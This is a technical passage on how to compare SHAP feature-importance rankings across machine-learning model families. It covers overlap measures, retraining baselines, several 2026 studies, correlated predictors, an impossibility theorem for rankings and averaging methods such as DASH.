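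Rank-biased overlap takes order into account and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or have only some items in common. It takes the fraction of features that two lists A and B share in their first d places, for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and averages these fractions with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

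$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

*Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) describes p as the probability of continuing to the next rank. The first five depths carry 67% of the weight when p = 0.8 and 97% when p = 0.5.

The measures can disagree sharply. The table below compares a ranking of 47 features with three altered versions of itself.

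| Change to the ranking | Spearman | Top-5 overlap | Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five features reverse their order | 0.998 | 1 | 0.53 |
| The first five swap places with the next five | 0.986 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The first five stay, the other 42 take a random order | 0.29 on average | 1 | 0.88 on average |

In the second row, the two lists share no top-five features, yet their Spearman correlation is almost perfect. The correlation weights every feature equally, and a move of five places is small in a list of 47.

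A long tail of unimportant features therefore tends to inflate Spearman's correlation. Suppose two models agree on which 10 of the 47 features matter but randomly order the features within the important and unimportant groups. Their Spearman correlation averages 0.50, while their top-5 overlap averages 0.35. A tail can also lower Spearman's correlation, as the third row shows. If sampling error determines the order of the tail, the correlation will be low even when the models agree on every feature that matters.

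Top-k overlap is easier to interpret, but the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features. With 47 features, two random top fives have an average overlap of 0.06. With only eight, they must share at least two features, and the average overlap is 0.47.

Rank-biased overlap needs some care with short lists because the formula assumes endless lists, so the sum has to stop somewhere. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) uses a version that gives no credit beyond the observed items, to avoid guessing how the lists would continue, so even identical lists score below 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares SHAP rankings with those from a logic-based alternative, using p = 0.5 and a depth of five because people can take in only a few features. With those settings, the maximum score is 0.97 if the sum stops at five.

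Ties are another difficulty, because every feature a tree ensemble never splits on has a SHAP value of exactly zero. Spearman's correlation usually gives tied features their average rank, but ordinary rank-biased overlap has to break ties arbitrarily. If the software breaks them by column order, two models will appear to agree about features that neither uses. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, developed versions that handle ties explicitly and found that the scores can differ substantially from the ordinary ones. The problem should be small when p is low, because the bottom of the ranking, where these ties fall, then has little weight.

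### A baseline from retrained models

A neural network trained twice on the same data, from different starting weights, can produce two different feature rankings. Low agreement between a network and a forest therefore shows a difference between the two model families only if rankings within each family agree more closely than rankings across them.

To measure this, a researcher can retrain each model many times, with a new random seed and a new sample of training rows each time, and compare the resulting rankings in pairs. If retrained models of one family correlate at r₁ and those of another at r₂, a rough benchmark for the correlation between families is

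$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If both families have the same underlying ranking and differ only by independent noise, the expected correlation between a network and a forest is the geometric mean of the two within-family correlations. For example, if networks correlate with each other at 0.5 and forests at 0.8, a network and a forest should correlate at about 0.63. Only a lower correlation would suggest that the two families rank features differently.

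Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same kind of ranking. A ranking averaged over 20 retrained models is much less noisy than one from a single model, so averaged rankings will usually agree more closely.

### Six models of freight shipments

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured agreement within and between models. Their data covered 5,964 international shipments of medicines and other health supplies. They trained a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and a set of boosted trees to predict whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship. The smallest network had one layer of two neurons, the next one layer of eight, and the largest three layers of 64.

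The study retrained every model 20 times on new random splits of the data and explained 100 test shipments each time. It used KernelSHAP with the same settings for all six models, which removes one of the main causes of spurious disagreement. For the logistic regression, the results matched the exact SHAP values almost perfectly. That match is weak evidence about sampling error in the other models, because KernelSHAP's regression fits a model without interactions exactly for almost any sufficiently large sample of coalitions.

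Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importances over the 20 runs and compared the six averaged rankings. Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 across the 15 pairs of models. The mean top-5 overlap was only 0.44, equivalent to about three shared features out of five. Individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 1.00.

The high Spearman correlations come largely from the low-ranked features. Of the 47 features, 38 are yes-or-no columns for the destination country, and 14 of those countries have fewer than 20 shipments. In an additive model, the mean absolute SHAP value of a yes-or-no feature is its effect multiplied by 2q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of rows with a "yes". This factor is 0.22 for Nigeria, which has 748 shipments, and 0.003 for a country with 10. A country with 10 shipments would need an effect about 65 times as large as Nigeria's to rank equally high, so rare destinations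 will rank near the bottom in almost any model.

Across retrained versions of the same model, the two measures put logistic regression and the tree ensembles in opposite orders. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with an average overlap of 0.80 for the boosted trees and 0.76 for the forest. The smallest network had an average overlap of only 0.38, but it was also the least accurate model and sometimes settled on a poor solution during training, so this figure is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

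These figures can't be compared directly with the figures comparing models, because they come from single runs and the others from averages. A direct comparison of the Spearman correlations would suggest that a forest agrees better with a neural network than with a retrained copy of itself. The top-5 figures have the same problem. But averaging 20 runs should remove most of the random variation, so an overlap of 0.44 between averaged rankings suggests that the models differ systematically.

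The largest network and the tree ensembles all concentrated importance on the quantity, unit price, weight and value of the shipment. Logistic regression and the two smaller networks gave much of their importance to destinations, especially Nigeria and Zambia, and to product groups. This split fits a difference in flexibility better than a difference between trees and networks, since a network with two neurons can't represent much more than a logistic regression can.

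The gap between the models was also larger than it looks from their accuracies alone. Accuracy ranged from 83.3% for the smallest network to 86.8% for the forest, but always predicting "air" would score 75.8%. The forest improved on that baseline by 11.0 percentage points and the smallest network by 7.5. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from patterns that the weaker models failed to learn.

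The overlap of 0.44 measures agreement on the 47 encoded columns, which represent only six original variables: four numeric ones, country and product group. Treating country as one feature would remove most of the tail of the ranking and could put country near the top for every model, so agreement on the six variables could be quite different.

### The freight study's deletion test

Balfaqih and Arief also tested whether the models use the features that SHAP ranks highest. They replaced each model's top five features with their average values and measured how much the predictions changed. They did the same with the top five from LIME's local linear models and with features in random order.

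| Features replaced | Average change in predicted probability | Predictions that switched class |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 percentage points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Replacing a yes-or-no column with its average gives it a value no real shipment has, such as 12% for whether the shipment goes to Nigeria. Drawing replacement values from real shipments instead gave a change of 19.3 points for SHAP and 5.9 for random features. SHAP's order also beat all 20 random orders for every model and every retraining.

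Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the disagreement between models reflects real differences rather than faults in the explanations. The test only partly supports this. Most of the 47 columns hardly affect any model, so a top five can easily matter more than five random columns. A ranking with fifth and tenth place swapped would probably pass as well, and errors of that kind are enough to lower the top-5 overlap. A more direct test would replace one model's top five columns in another model's input. If the forest's predictions changed much more when its own top five were replaced than when the logistic regression's were, the two lists would reflect a real difference in what the models use.

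### A comparison across 24 datasets

The largest head-to-head comparison is *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), where "hypothesis class" means model family. The study trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features, using three random seeds. It then compared the models' SHAP values row by row on the test rows where all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total.

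The paper made 93,510 comparisons, ten for each of 9,351 rows. The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Within the tree family, correlations were 0.71 to 0.73 among the three boosting programs and about 0.60 between those programs and the random forest. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of comparisons, a result the paper calls the "explanation lottery".

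These correlations compare explanations of single rows, whereas those in the freight study compare global importances. The published code also ranks the SHAP values with their signs, so a feature that strongly lowers the prediction comes last and unimportant features fall in the middle. When many features are unimportant, small errors can reorder much of the list. This may be one reason why agreement between tree and linear models fell to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features.

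The two models differed on at least one of their top three features in 77% of comparisons, but they shared none of the three in only 8%. On census data, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age.

One of the paper's examples shows less disagreement than reported. For a defendant in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, XGBoost ranks prior convictions first and age second, while the logistic regression reverses them. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two rankings. Recalculating it from the published weights, with missing features ranked last, gives about 0.66, which is too high to count as serious disagreement by the paper's threshold.

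### What could produce the gap besides model family

The study concludes that model family is what drives the disagreement. Its design leaves several other possibilities open.

The study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so every comparison between a tree model and the logistic regression also compared two explainers. The paper doesn't specify which version of TreeSHAP it used, and the path-dependent version computes a different quantity from KernelSHAP. The study found that KernelSHAP's values varied little between runs, which rules out random error as the main cause of the disagreement, but not a systematic difference between the explainers.

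A second check used LIME for every model on five datasets. Tree models then agreed with one another at 0.658 and with the logistic regression at 0.580, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which would make all models look more alike. That is plausible, but the gap would also shrink if mismatched explainers had caused part of it. Running KernelSHAP on all five models would help separate the two explanations.

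The study calls models "prediction-equivalent" when they assign the same class, but SHAP explains a model's numerical output. If one model gives a borrower a 51% chance of default and another gives 99%, both predict default, but their SHAP values must differ because they add up to different totals. The study therefore shows that models can agree on labels without agreeing on explanations, which is useful because people often compare models by their labels. It doesn't show that explanations can differ between models with the same outputs, which the theorem by Miroshnikov and colleagues rules out for conditional SHAP.

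The paper presents a third experiment as its central result. The experiment used the same data split for every model on 20 datasets to remove the effects of training. XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at 0.369, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds correlated at exactly 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model, which would explain the perfect correlation. Retraining on resampled rows would give a more realistic baseline, as would the agreement of 0.676 between different tree models.

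### The theorem and its exceptions

The study also offers a theorem that if features interact in the process that generated the data, tree models will agree with one another better than they agree with linear models, however much data there is. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other features. A tree model can learn an interaction, and its SHAP value for one feature then changes with the value of another, which reverses the order of the features on some rows. According to the paper, as the data grow, tree models converge on the same function and so on the same SHAP values, while the linear model stays different.

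The convergence step requires only that two models compute the same function, so it would also apply to a tree and a linear model with identical outputs. The gap exists because a linear model can't reproduce the interaction, so its outputs differ from the tree's. In effect, the theorem shows that models computing different functions have different SHAP values, which is less surprising than the paper's title suggests.

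According to the theorem, the gap disappears in exactly two cases, one of which is when the data contain no interactions. This can't be right as stated, because a curved effect alone can make the model families rank features differently. Suppose the outcome is x₁² + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and symmetric around zero. There is no interaction, but the best linear model gives x₁ a weight of zero and ranks x₂ first, while a tree model can learn that x₁ matters more.

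The other exception covers two families that can approximate the same functions. Trees and neural networks fall under it because either can approximate any reasonable function if it is large enough. The paper says that the theorem extends to neural networks, but this exception means it does not apply when they are compared with trees. Any disagreement between networks and trees must therefore have another cause.

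### Neural networks and trees

The study's last comparison adds neural networks. The final column of the table applies the benchmark from above, √(r₁r₂), to the study's averages.

| Comparison | Mean Spearman | Correlations below 0.5 | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear–linear | 0.827 | 6.7% | – |
| Tree–tree | 0.717 | 10.0% | – |
| Neural–neural | 0.552 | 34.4% | – |
| Linear–tree | 0.525 | 40.1% | 0.77 |
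| Neural–tree | 0.509 | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Linear–neural | 0.509 | 46.9% | 0.68 |

Feature rankings from a neural network and a tree model agreed almost as well (0.509) as those from two neural networks (0.552). Thackshanaramana suggests that networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions with similar predictions, and acknowledges that the small gap doesn't fit the paper's account neatly.

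Noise within the two families would account for about three-quarters of the neural–tree disagreement, according to the benchmark. The benchmark is approximate, partly because the tree–tree figure compares XGBoost with random forests rather than retrained copies of one model. Still, the observed neural–tree agreement of 0.509 is below the benchmark of 0.63, so something besides noise probably contributes.

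If the study again used different explainers, they could account for the disagreement. Networks and trees also behave differently on the off-distribution inputs that marginal SHAP creates, and they may rely on different features from a correlated group. Although both can in principle approximate the same functions, they may not learn the same one from a few thousand rows. Neither the study nor a comparison of one network with one forest can separate these causes.

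### Cases of high and low agreement

Tree ensembles and neural networks produce very similar rankings on some datasets. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to split a model into main effects and interactions, and reports SHAP importances for XGBoost and a neural network on five datasets. It doesn't compare the two families, but its figures allow the comparison.

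| Dataset | Features | Spearman | Top-5 overlap | Top-5 overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Agreement was high even though the comparison used path-dependent TreeSHAP for XGBoost and KernelSHAP for the network. Using different explainers therefore doesn't always cause large disagreements, at least in global rankings of a few features. The comparison included only one model of each family per dataset, so it has no baseline for how much the rankings change when a model is retrained.

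The electrical grid data show why it helps to look at importances as well as ranks. In both models, eight features each had between 10% and 15% of the total importance, and the other four had about 1% or less. The models agreed about which features matter, and most of the differences in rank came from features that were nearly tied.

At the other extreme, *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) studied why a face-recognition system gives some pairs of photos unusually high or low similarity scores. The study used a neural network, LightGBM and another boosting program to predict these extreme scores from attributes of the photos. The two boosting models' importances correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.84, but the network's correlated with theirs at only 0.18 to 0.36.

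Despite these low correlations, all three models ranked age difference and image quality highly for pairs of photos of the same person. Much of the disagreement was probably further down the list. The models used the sum and the difference of about 70 attributes across each pair. Several attributes were near duplicates, such as two age estimates and two sunglasses indicators, so many features were interchangeable. The network also predicted better. For the lowest 1% of same-person scores, its error was 33% lower than that of a constant prediction, compared with 25% to 26% lower for the boosting models.

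Using the same methods, Lin and Fukuyama found full agreement on the top features in one dataset and none in another. In simulated data where two of ten features had by far the strongest effects, a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network all ranked those two highest. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, the three models had no leading pixels in common. XGBoost and the network were 96% and 98% accurate, but both spread importance almost evenly over the pixels. No single pixel identifies a digit, so many different selections of pixels work about equally well.

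In these examples, agreement is highest when a few distinct features have much larger effects than the rest, and lowest when many overlapping features have small effects. Simple relationships may also increase agreement. In the five datasets with high agreement, main effects and pairwise interactions accounted for at least 85% of the variation in each model's predictions. These influences are hard to separate because there are so few datasets, and the ones with simple relationships also had few features.

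How far the rankings agree may depend partly on how similar the models' predictions are. None of these studies reports the correlation between two models' numerical outputs on the same test rows. The correlation takes seconds to compute, and it would show whether two models with different rankings had learned different functions or had reached similar predictions through different features.

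## Handling correlated predictors

Many datasets contain several measurements of nearly the same thing. A model can get the information from any of them, so its SHAP ranking depends on how the training algorithm selects among them. Two model families that use these measurements differently will produce different rankings even if they predict equally well.

### How each family divides the credit

Suppose features A and B and the outcome each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and A and B have a correlation of 0.9. In the sample, A correlates with the outcome at 0.82 and B at 0.80. Ordinary linear regression gives A a coefficient of 0.53 and B a coefficient of 0.33. In another sample of a few hundred rows, B could easily have the larger coefficient.

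Lasso adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. In this example, a penalty above 0.82 removes both features. Between 0.62 and 0.82, lasso keeps only A, so B's marginal SHAP values are all zero. Below 0.62, it keeps both, with A's coefficient always 0.2 higher than B's. Lasso therefore picks a single feature only when the penalty is large compared with what the second feature adds.

A simplified form of boosting behaves much like lasso. In each round, it adds a small multiple of whichever feature has the higher covariance with the remaining error. It starts with A, and each step of size ε lowers the covariance with A by ε and the covariance with B by 0.9ε, so B catches up only when A's coefficient reaches 0.2. After that, the algorithm alternates between them. If A and B had a correlation of 0.99, A's coefficient would have to reach 2 before B caught up, but A alone would use up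 nearly all the signal by the time its coefficient reached 0.82. Boosting tends to keep using the feature it split on first because even a tiny lead takes many rounds to disappear.

According to a guide in the XGBoost documentation, in the extreme case of two identical features, boosting puts all the importance on one of them, while a random forest splits it about evenly. The guide adds that boosting does not always behave this simply in practice.

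Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that when a boosted model uses one of several correlated features first, the remaining errors change in a way that makes the model more likely to use that feature again. They simulated groups of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of its group's importance kept growing. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat.

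The growth is clear, but its cause is less certain. In the simplified version above, each step on A shrinks A's lead. The study's largest model, with about 15,000 trees, had a test error 24% higher than the averaged models, and its rankings were less stable even when the features were uncorrelated, so overfitting may be part of the cause.

A random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split. When A is not in the subset, B can take its place, so importance spreads across the group, though not always evenly. *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies* (2020) gives an example in which some redundant features had far more importance than others because of small differences in information or pure chance. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that when the forest compares several features at each split, a relevant feature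 can end up with no importance at all. Only features that provide information no others do are guaranteed a positive score. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), adding copies of a relevant variable also changes the importance of the remaining variables.

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) showed in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* that spreading importance across correlated features can even rank irrelevant features highest. In their simulation, the outcome was X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and three other features had no effect. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. On average over 1,000 simulated datasets, a forest gave all three irrelevant features more importance than X₁ or X₂. This happened because each irrelevant feature has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with the outcome, while X₁ and X₂ each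 have only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The forest also considered just two features at each split, so 30% of the time it had only irrelevant ones to choose from. These forest studies measured importance by how much a feature's splits reduce the error. SHAP values are a different measure, but they depend on the same splits.

In a neural network, the division of credit between correlated predictors depends on the initial weights and on regularisation, which discourages large weights. Suppose two input columns are identical. They then affect each first-layer neuron only through the sum of their two weights, and gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes this difference and leaves the columns with equal credit. A penalty on absolute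 weights doesn't do this, because the penalty on two positive weights depends only on their sum.

### The Attribution Impossibility

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in the model being explained.
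- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem needs one condition, called the Rashomon property. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, there must be one model in which j is more important and another in which k is.

Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Since it is complete, it ranks one feature of the pair above the other, say j above k. Since it is stable, it ranks j above k for every model, including the one in which k is more important. But a faithful ranking would put k above j for that model, which is a contradiction.

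Caraker and colleagues verified this proof in the proof checker Lean, assuming only the Rashomon property. The result is close to a restatement of that property, since one fixed order can't match two opposite ones. They call the proof deliberately simple and see their contribution as finding the right way to frame the problem.

Correlation between two features makes it likely that equally good models will rank them differently, although the proof doesn't involve correlation. If features j and k are interchangeable in the process that generates the data, swapping them inside a model gives an equally accurate model with the two importances swapped. Across datasets, a training algorithm that ignores column order will therefore rank each feature higher half the time, leaving aside exact ties. Within one dataset, however, j may happen to predict slightly better, and retraining with new random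 seeds could rank it higher every time.

Real features are rarely identical. If the gap between two features' importances has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across retrained models, a single model reverses the average order with a probability of about Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chance of reversal is 31% when Δ is half of σ and 2% when Δ is twice σ.

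High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues retrained XGBoost 50 times on breast tumour data and measured the flip rate, the share of models that put two predictors in their less common order. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their flip rate was 48%. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2% because their importances differ more. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, even though one had a correlation of 0.86.

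### Bounds that need more assumptions

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly boosting divides credit. Their formula for the first feature's importance divided by another's in the same group is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose features A and B have correlation ρ and a boosted tree model uses A first. The part of B that A can't predict then has a variance of 1 − ρ². If boosting splits on A and B in the ratio 1 to 1 − ρ², and importance is proportional to the number of splits, then A's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times B's, or about 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. The core theorem doesn't need these two modelling assumptions. Lean confirms that the formula follows from them, but not that they describe real boosted trees.

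The observed imbalance was much smaller. The table compares the ratio of split counts in XGBoost models to the formula and to a corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²).

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Original formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
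| Corrected formula, α = 2/π | 1.06 | 1.45 | 2.06 |

The correction accounts for a single split capturing only part of a feature's signal. Splitting a normally distributed feature at its middle and replacing each half by its average keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. The corrected formula works fairly well for trees with one split, but not for deeper ones. At depth 10, the ratio was 2.23 even at a correlation of 0.3, so most of that imbalance must have another cause. The assumption about importance is also rough. On the tumour data, the standard deviation of importance per split across features was about 35% of the mean for one-split trees and 66% for depth-6 trees. Caraker and colleagues advise treating these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

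The claim that lasso has an infinite ratio at any positive correlation depends on lasso always keeping exactly one feature from a group. That isn't generally true, since lasso kept both A and B in the example when the penalty was below 0.62. The informal argument that the ratio for forests approaches 1 as the number of trees grows requires every feature in the group to be equally likely to be chosen for a split.

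### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with more.

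A dataset counts toward the 68% if just one pair of features flips, even if neither feature matters much, and datasets with many features have many more pairs that could flip. Caraker and colleagues call the figure conservative because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is close to 10%. But they also calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. With 50 such pairs, at least one would almost certainly cross it if the pairs were independent. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that 68% of published rankings have the wrong features at the top.

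Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the tumour data. Across 20 networks explained with KernelSHAP, 87% of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% for XGBoost. KernelSHAP's own error explains little of this instability. When Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples, 11% of pairs were unstable with samples of 50 rows and 4% were unstable with 200 rows.

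Correlation can't explain all of the networks' instability either. By the paper's grouping, about 69% of the pairs shared a correlated group, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs did not. The XGBoost figure includes some variation from the data, since each model had its own split into training and test rows. It fell from 37% to 23% when both sets of rows were fixed. The results also come from a single dataset of 569 tumours, so they are weak evidence about networks in general.

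### The Bank of England simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino compared feature rankings with a known correct ranking. They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance is the accuracy lost when a feature's values are shuffled.

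In the simulation, the size of each feature's coefficient served as its true importance, and Spearman's correlation measured agreement between the true and estimated rankings for the top ten features. Across 500 runs with independent features, agreement was close to 1. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

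Linear regression should be an exception. The standard error of a feature's coefficient depends on the noise, the number of rows and how well the other features predict that feature. Suppose the noise and the feature both have a standard deviation of 1, and the other features explain 80% of the feature's variance. With 50,000 rows, the standard error is only about 0.01. For a linear model, marginal SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance depend only on the size of each coefficient and the spread of each feature, regardless of how the features are correlated. If the features have equal spread, all three methods should recover the true ranking almost perfectly.

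Any large drop for linear regression would therefore need another explanation. Some features might be almost exact combinations of others. If the other features explained 99.9% of a feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient would rise to 0.14, enough to reorder many coefficients. The correlated features might also have unequal spreads, or the regression might shrink its coefficients. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations would share credit among correlated features even if the coefficients were exactly right. Comparing only ten features makes all these effects look larger, because a few swaps in rank can greatly lower the correlation between rankings.

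For the other models, it matters whether a coefficient is the right measure of importance. The coefficient shows how much the simulated outcome changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still be the best single predictor, as in the simulation by Fröhlich and colleagues. A forest that relies on such a feature may predict well, and a SHAP ranking that puts it first would describe the forest correctly but fail the Bank's test. The simulation is good evidence against treating SHAP rankings as estimates of coefficients, but it doesn't show whether SHAP misdescribed the models or the models used the features differently from the simulation.

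The definition of the true ranking can also greatly change the result. In their simulation of first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues gave every feature within a correlated group the same true importance. A single XGBoost model's SHAP ranking then had an agreement of 0.978 with the true ranking, even with correlations of 0.9 within groups. That figure covers all 50 features rather than the top ten, but it shows that a ranking can still be accurate when features are strongly correlated. Correlated features are harder to rank when their effects differ.

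### Grouping features

The simplest remedy is to report one importance for each group of correlated features. As with encoded columns, this means adding the features' SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values. In the earlier example with the models x₁, x₂ and their average, the pair's importance is about 0.8 in all three models, although the individual features' marginal SHAP values differ greatly between models.

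*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset paper on water quality and simulated attacks, illustrates how much steadier rankings of groups can be than rankings of individual columns. Its dataset contains noisy and rescaled copies of the original measurements. In a random forest fitted only to the real rows, eight of the nine most important columns belonged to the temperature group or the dissolved-solids group. Within the temperature group, a rescaled copy ranked first overall and the original measurement third. Concluding from this ranking that temperature matters is therefore safer than making any claim about a particular column.

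Grouping correlated predictors doesn't remove all differences between models. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) trained a neural network on a set of informative features, then trained another after adding two redundant and two irrelevant ones. Summing the second network's SHAP values didn't recover the first network's values. The extra inputs can change the function the network learns, and summing can't reverse that change.

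Grouping does not rank the features within a group, and choosing the groups takes judgement. If A correlates with B and B with C, but A hardly correlates with C, there is no natural way to divide them. Large groups also tend to rank above small ones simply because they contain more features. Cickovic and Serafino recommend group-level explanations but warn that with many correlated variables, defining the groups can become a research task in itself. For a comparison between model families, it seems best to define the groups from subject knowledge and the correlations before looking at any SHAP values, and to use the same groups for every model.

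### Dropping or decorrelating features

Another option is to keep one feature from each group and retrain. In the example with A and B, linear regression still explains 67% of the outcome's variance after B is dropped, down from 69%. But A's coefficient rises from 0.53 to 0.82, because A now stands in for B as well. A's higher importance is correct for the new model but would overstate what A contributes alone. The choice of feature to keep may also be arbitrary.

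Dropping exact or noisy copies of a feature is easier to justify than dropping distinct measurements, which can lose useful information. After *AquaSense-ICS* removed 20 copied columns, a forest trained on the remaining eight was 99% accurate, and temperature and dissolved solids still ranked highest. When researchers drop distinct measurements, they should check accuracy for every model family, because the loss may differ between a forest and a network.

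Principal component analysis replaces the original features with linearly uncorrelated combinations of them, but a component that mixes income, debt and age is hard to interpret. Translating its importance back to the original features would again require dividing credit among correlated features.

Fröhlich and colleagues decorrelate features during training instead. In a forest, before evaluating a split on a feature, they reweight the rows so that the feature is roughly independent of the others. In a neural network, they pick one feature for each small batch of training rows, favouring features with a strong current influence, and reweight the batch in the same way. The method consistently improved importance scores in their simulations.

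Reweighting can put most of the weight on a few rows, which leaves less data to learn from. The method therefore has a setting for the minimum effective sample size. Lowering this minimum removes more of the correlation but makes predictions worse. Training on the reweighted data also produces a new model, so its importances don't explain the original model.

### Conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP shares credit among correlated features without changing the model, but two models can still rank those features in opposite orders, as the three-model example showed. Caraker and colleagues extend their theorem to conditional SHAP. If two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles, swapping them in a model also swaps their conditional SHAP values, so the same contradiction follows.

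Caraker and colleagues also claim, based on their experiments, that switching to conditional SHAP brings no benefit when two features' effects are similar. The experiments don't test this, because they used the shap package's interventional option, which computes marginal SHAP. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a definitive test of conditional values. The results are also inconsistent. With correlations of 0.9 and coefficients that differed by 0.2, one set of simulations had a flip rate of 48% and another had no flips.

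The main drawbacks of conditional SHAP are extra computation and estimation error, and Cickovic and Serafino consider it impractical for routine use with many features.

### Averaging over retrained models

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) trains many models and averages their explanations. In the version that Caraker and colleagues tested, it has four main steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree may use only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
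2. Keep the models whose validation error is close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 of these that use the features in different ways.
4. Average their marginal SHAP values for each row and feature.

The later paper on the impossibility theorem averages each model's mean absolute SHAP values instead. The two versions can differ if a feature's SHAP value is positive in one model and negative in another, because the signed values cancel when averaged.

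The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings from repeated runs of each method, with the same data every time.

| Dataset | Best single model | Average over random seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, 30 features | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors, 81 features | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing, 8 features | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging independent models. In simulations with linear effects, averaging models retrained with new seeds worked as well as DASH. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without selecting for diversity scored 0.976, slightly better than DASH. DASH did better in simulations with non-linear effects and correlations of 0.9, scoring 0.887 against 0.857 for averaging over seeds. On the tumour data, a single random forest scored 0.922, about the same as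 DASH, because a forest already averages independent trees.

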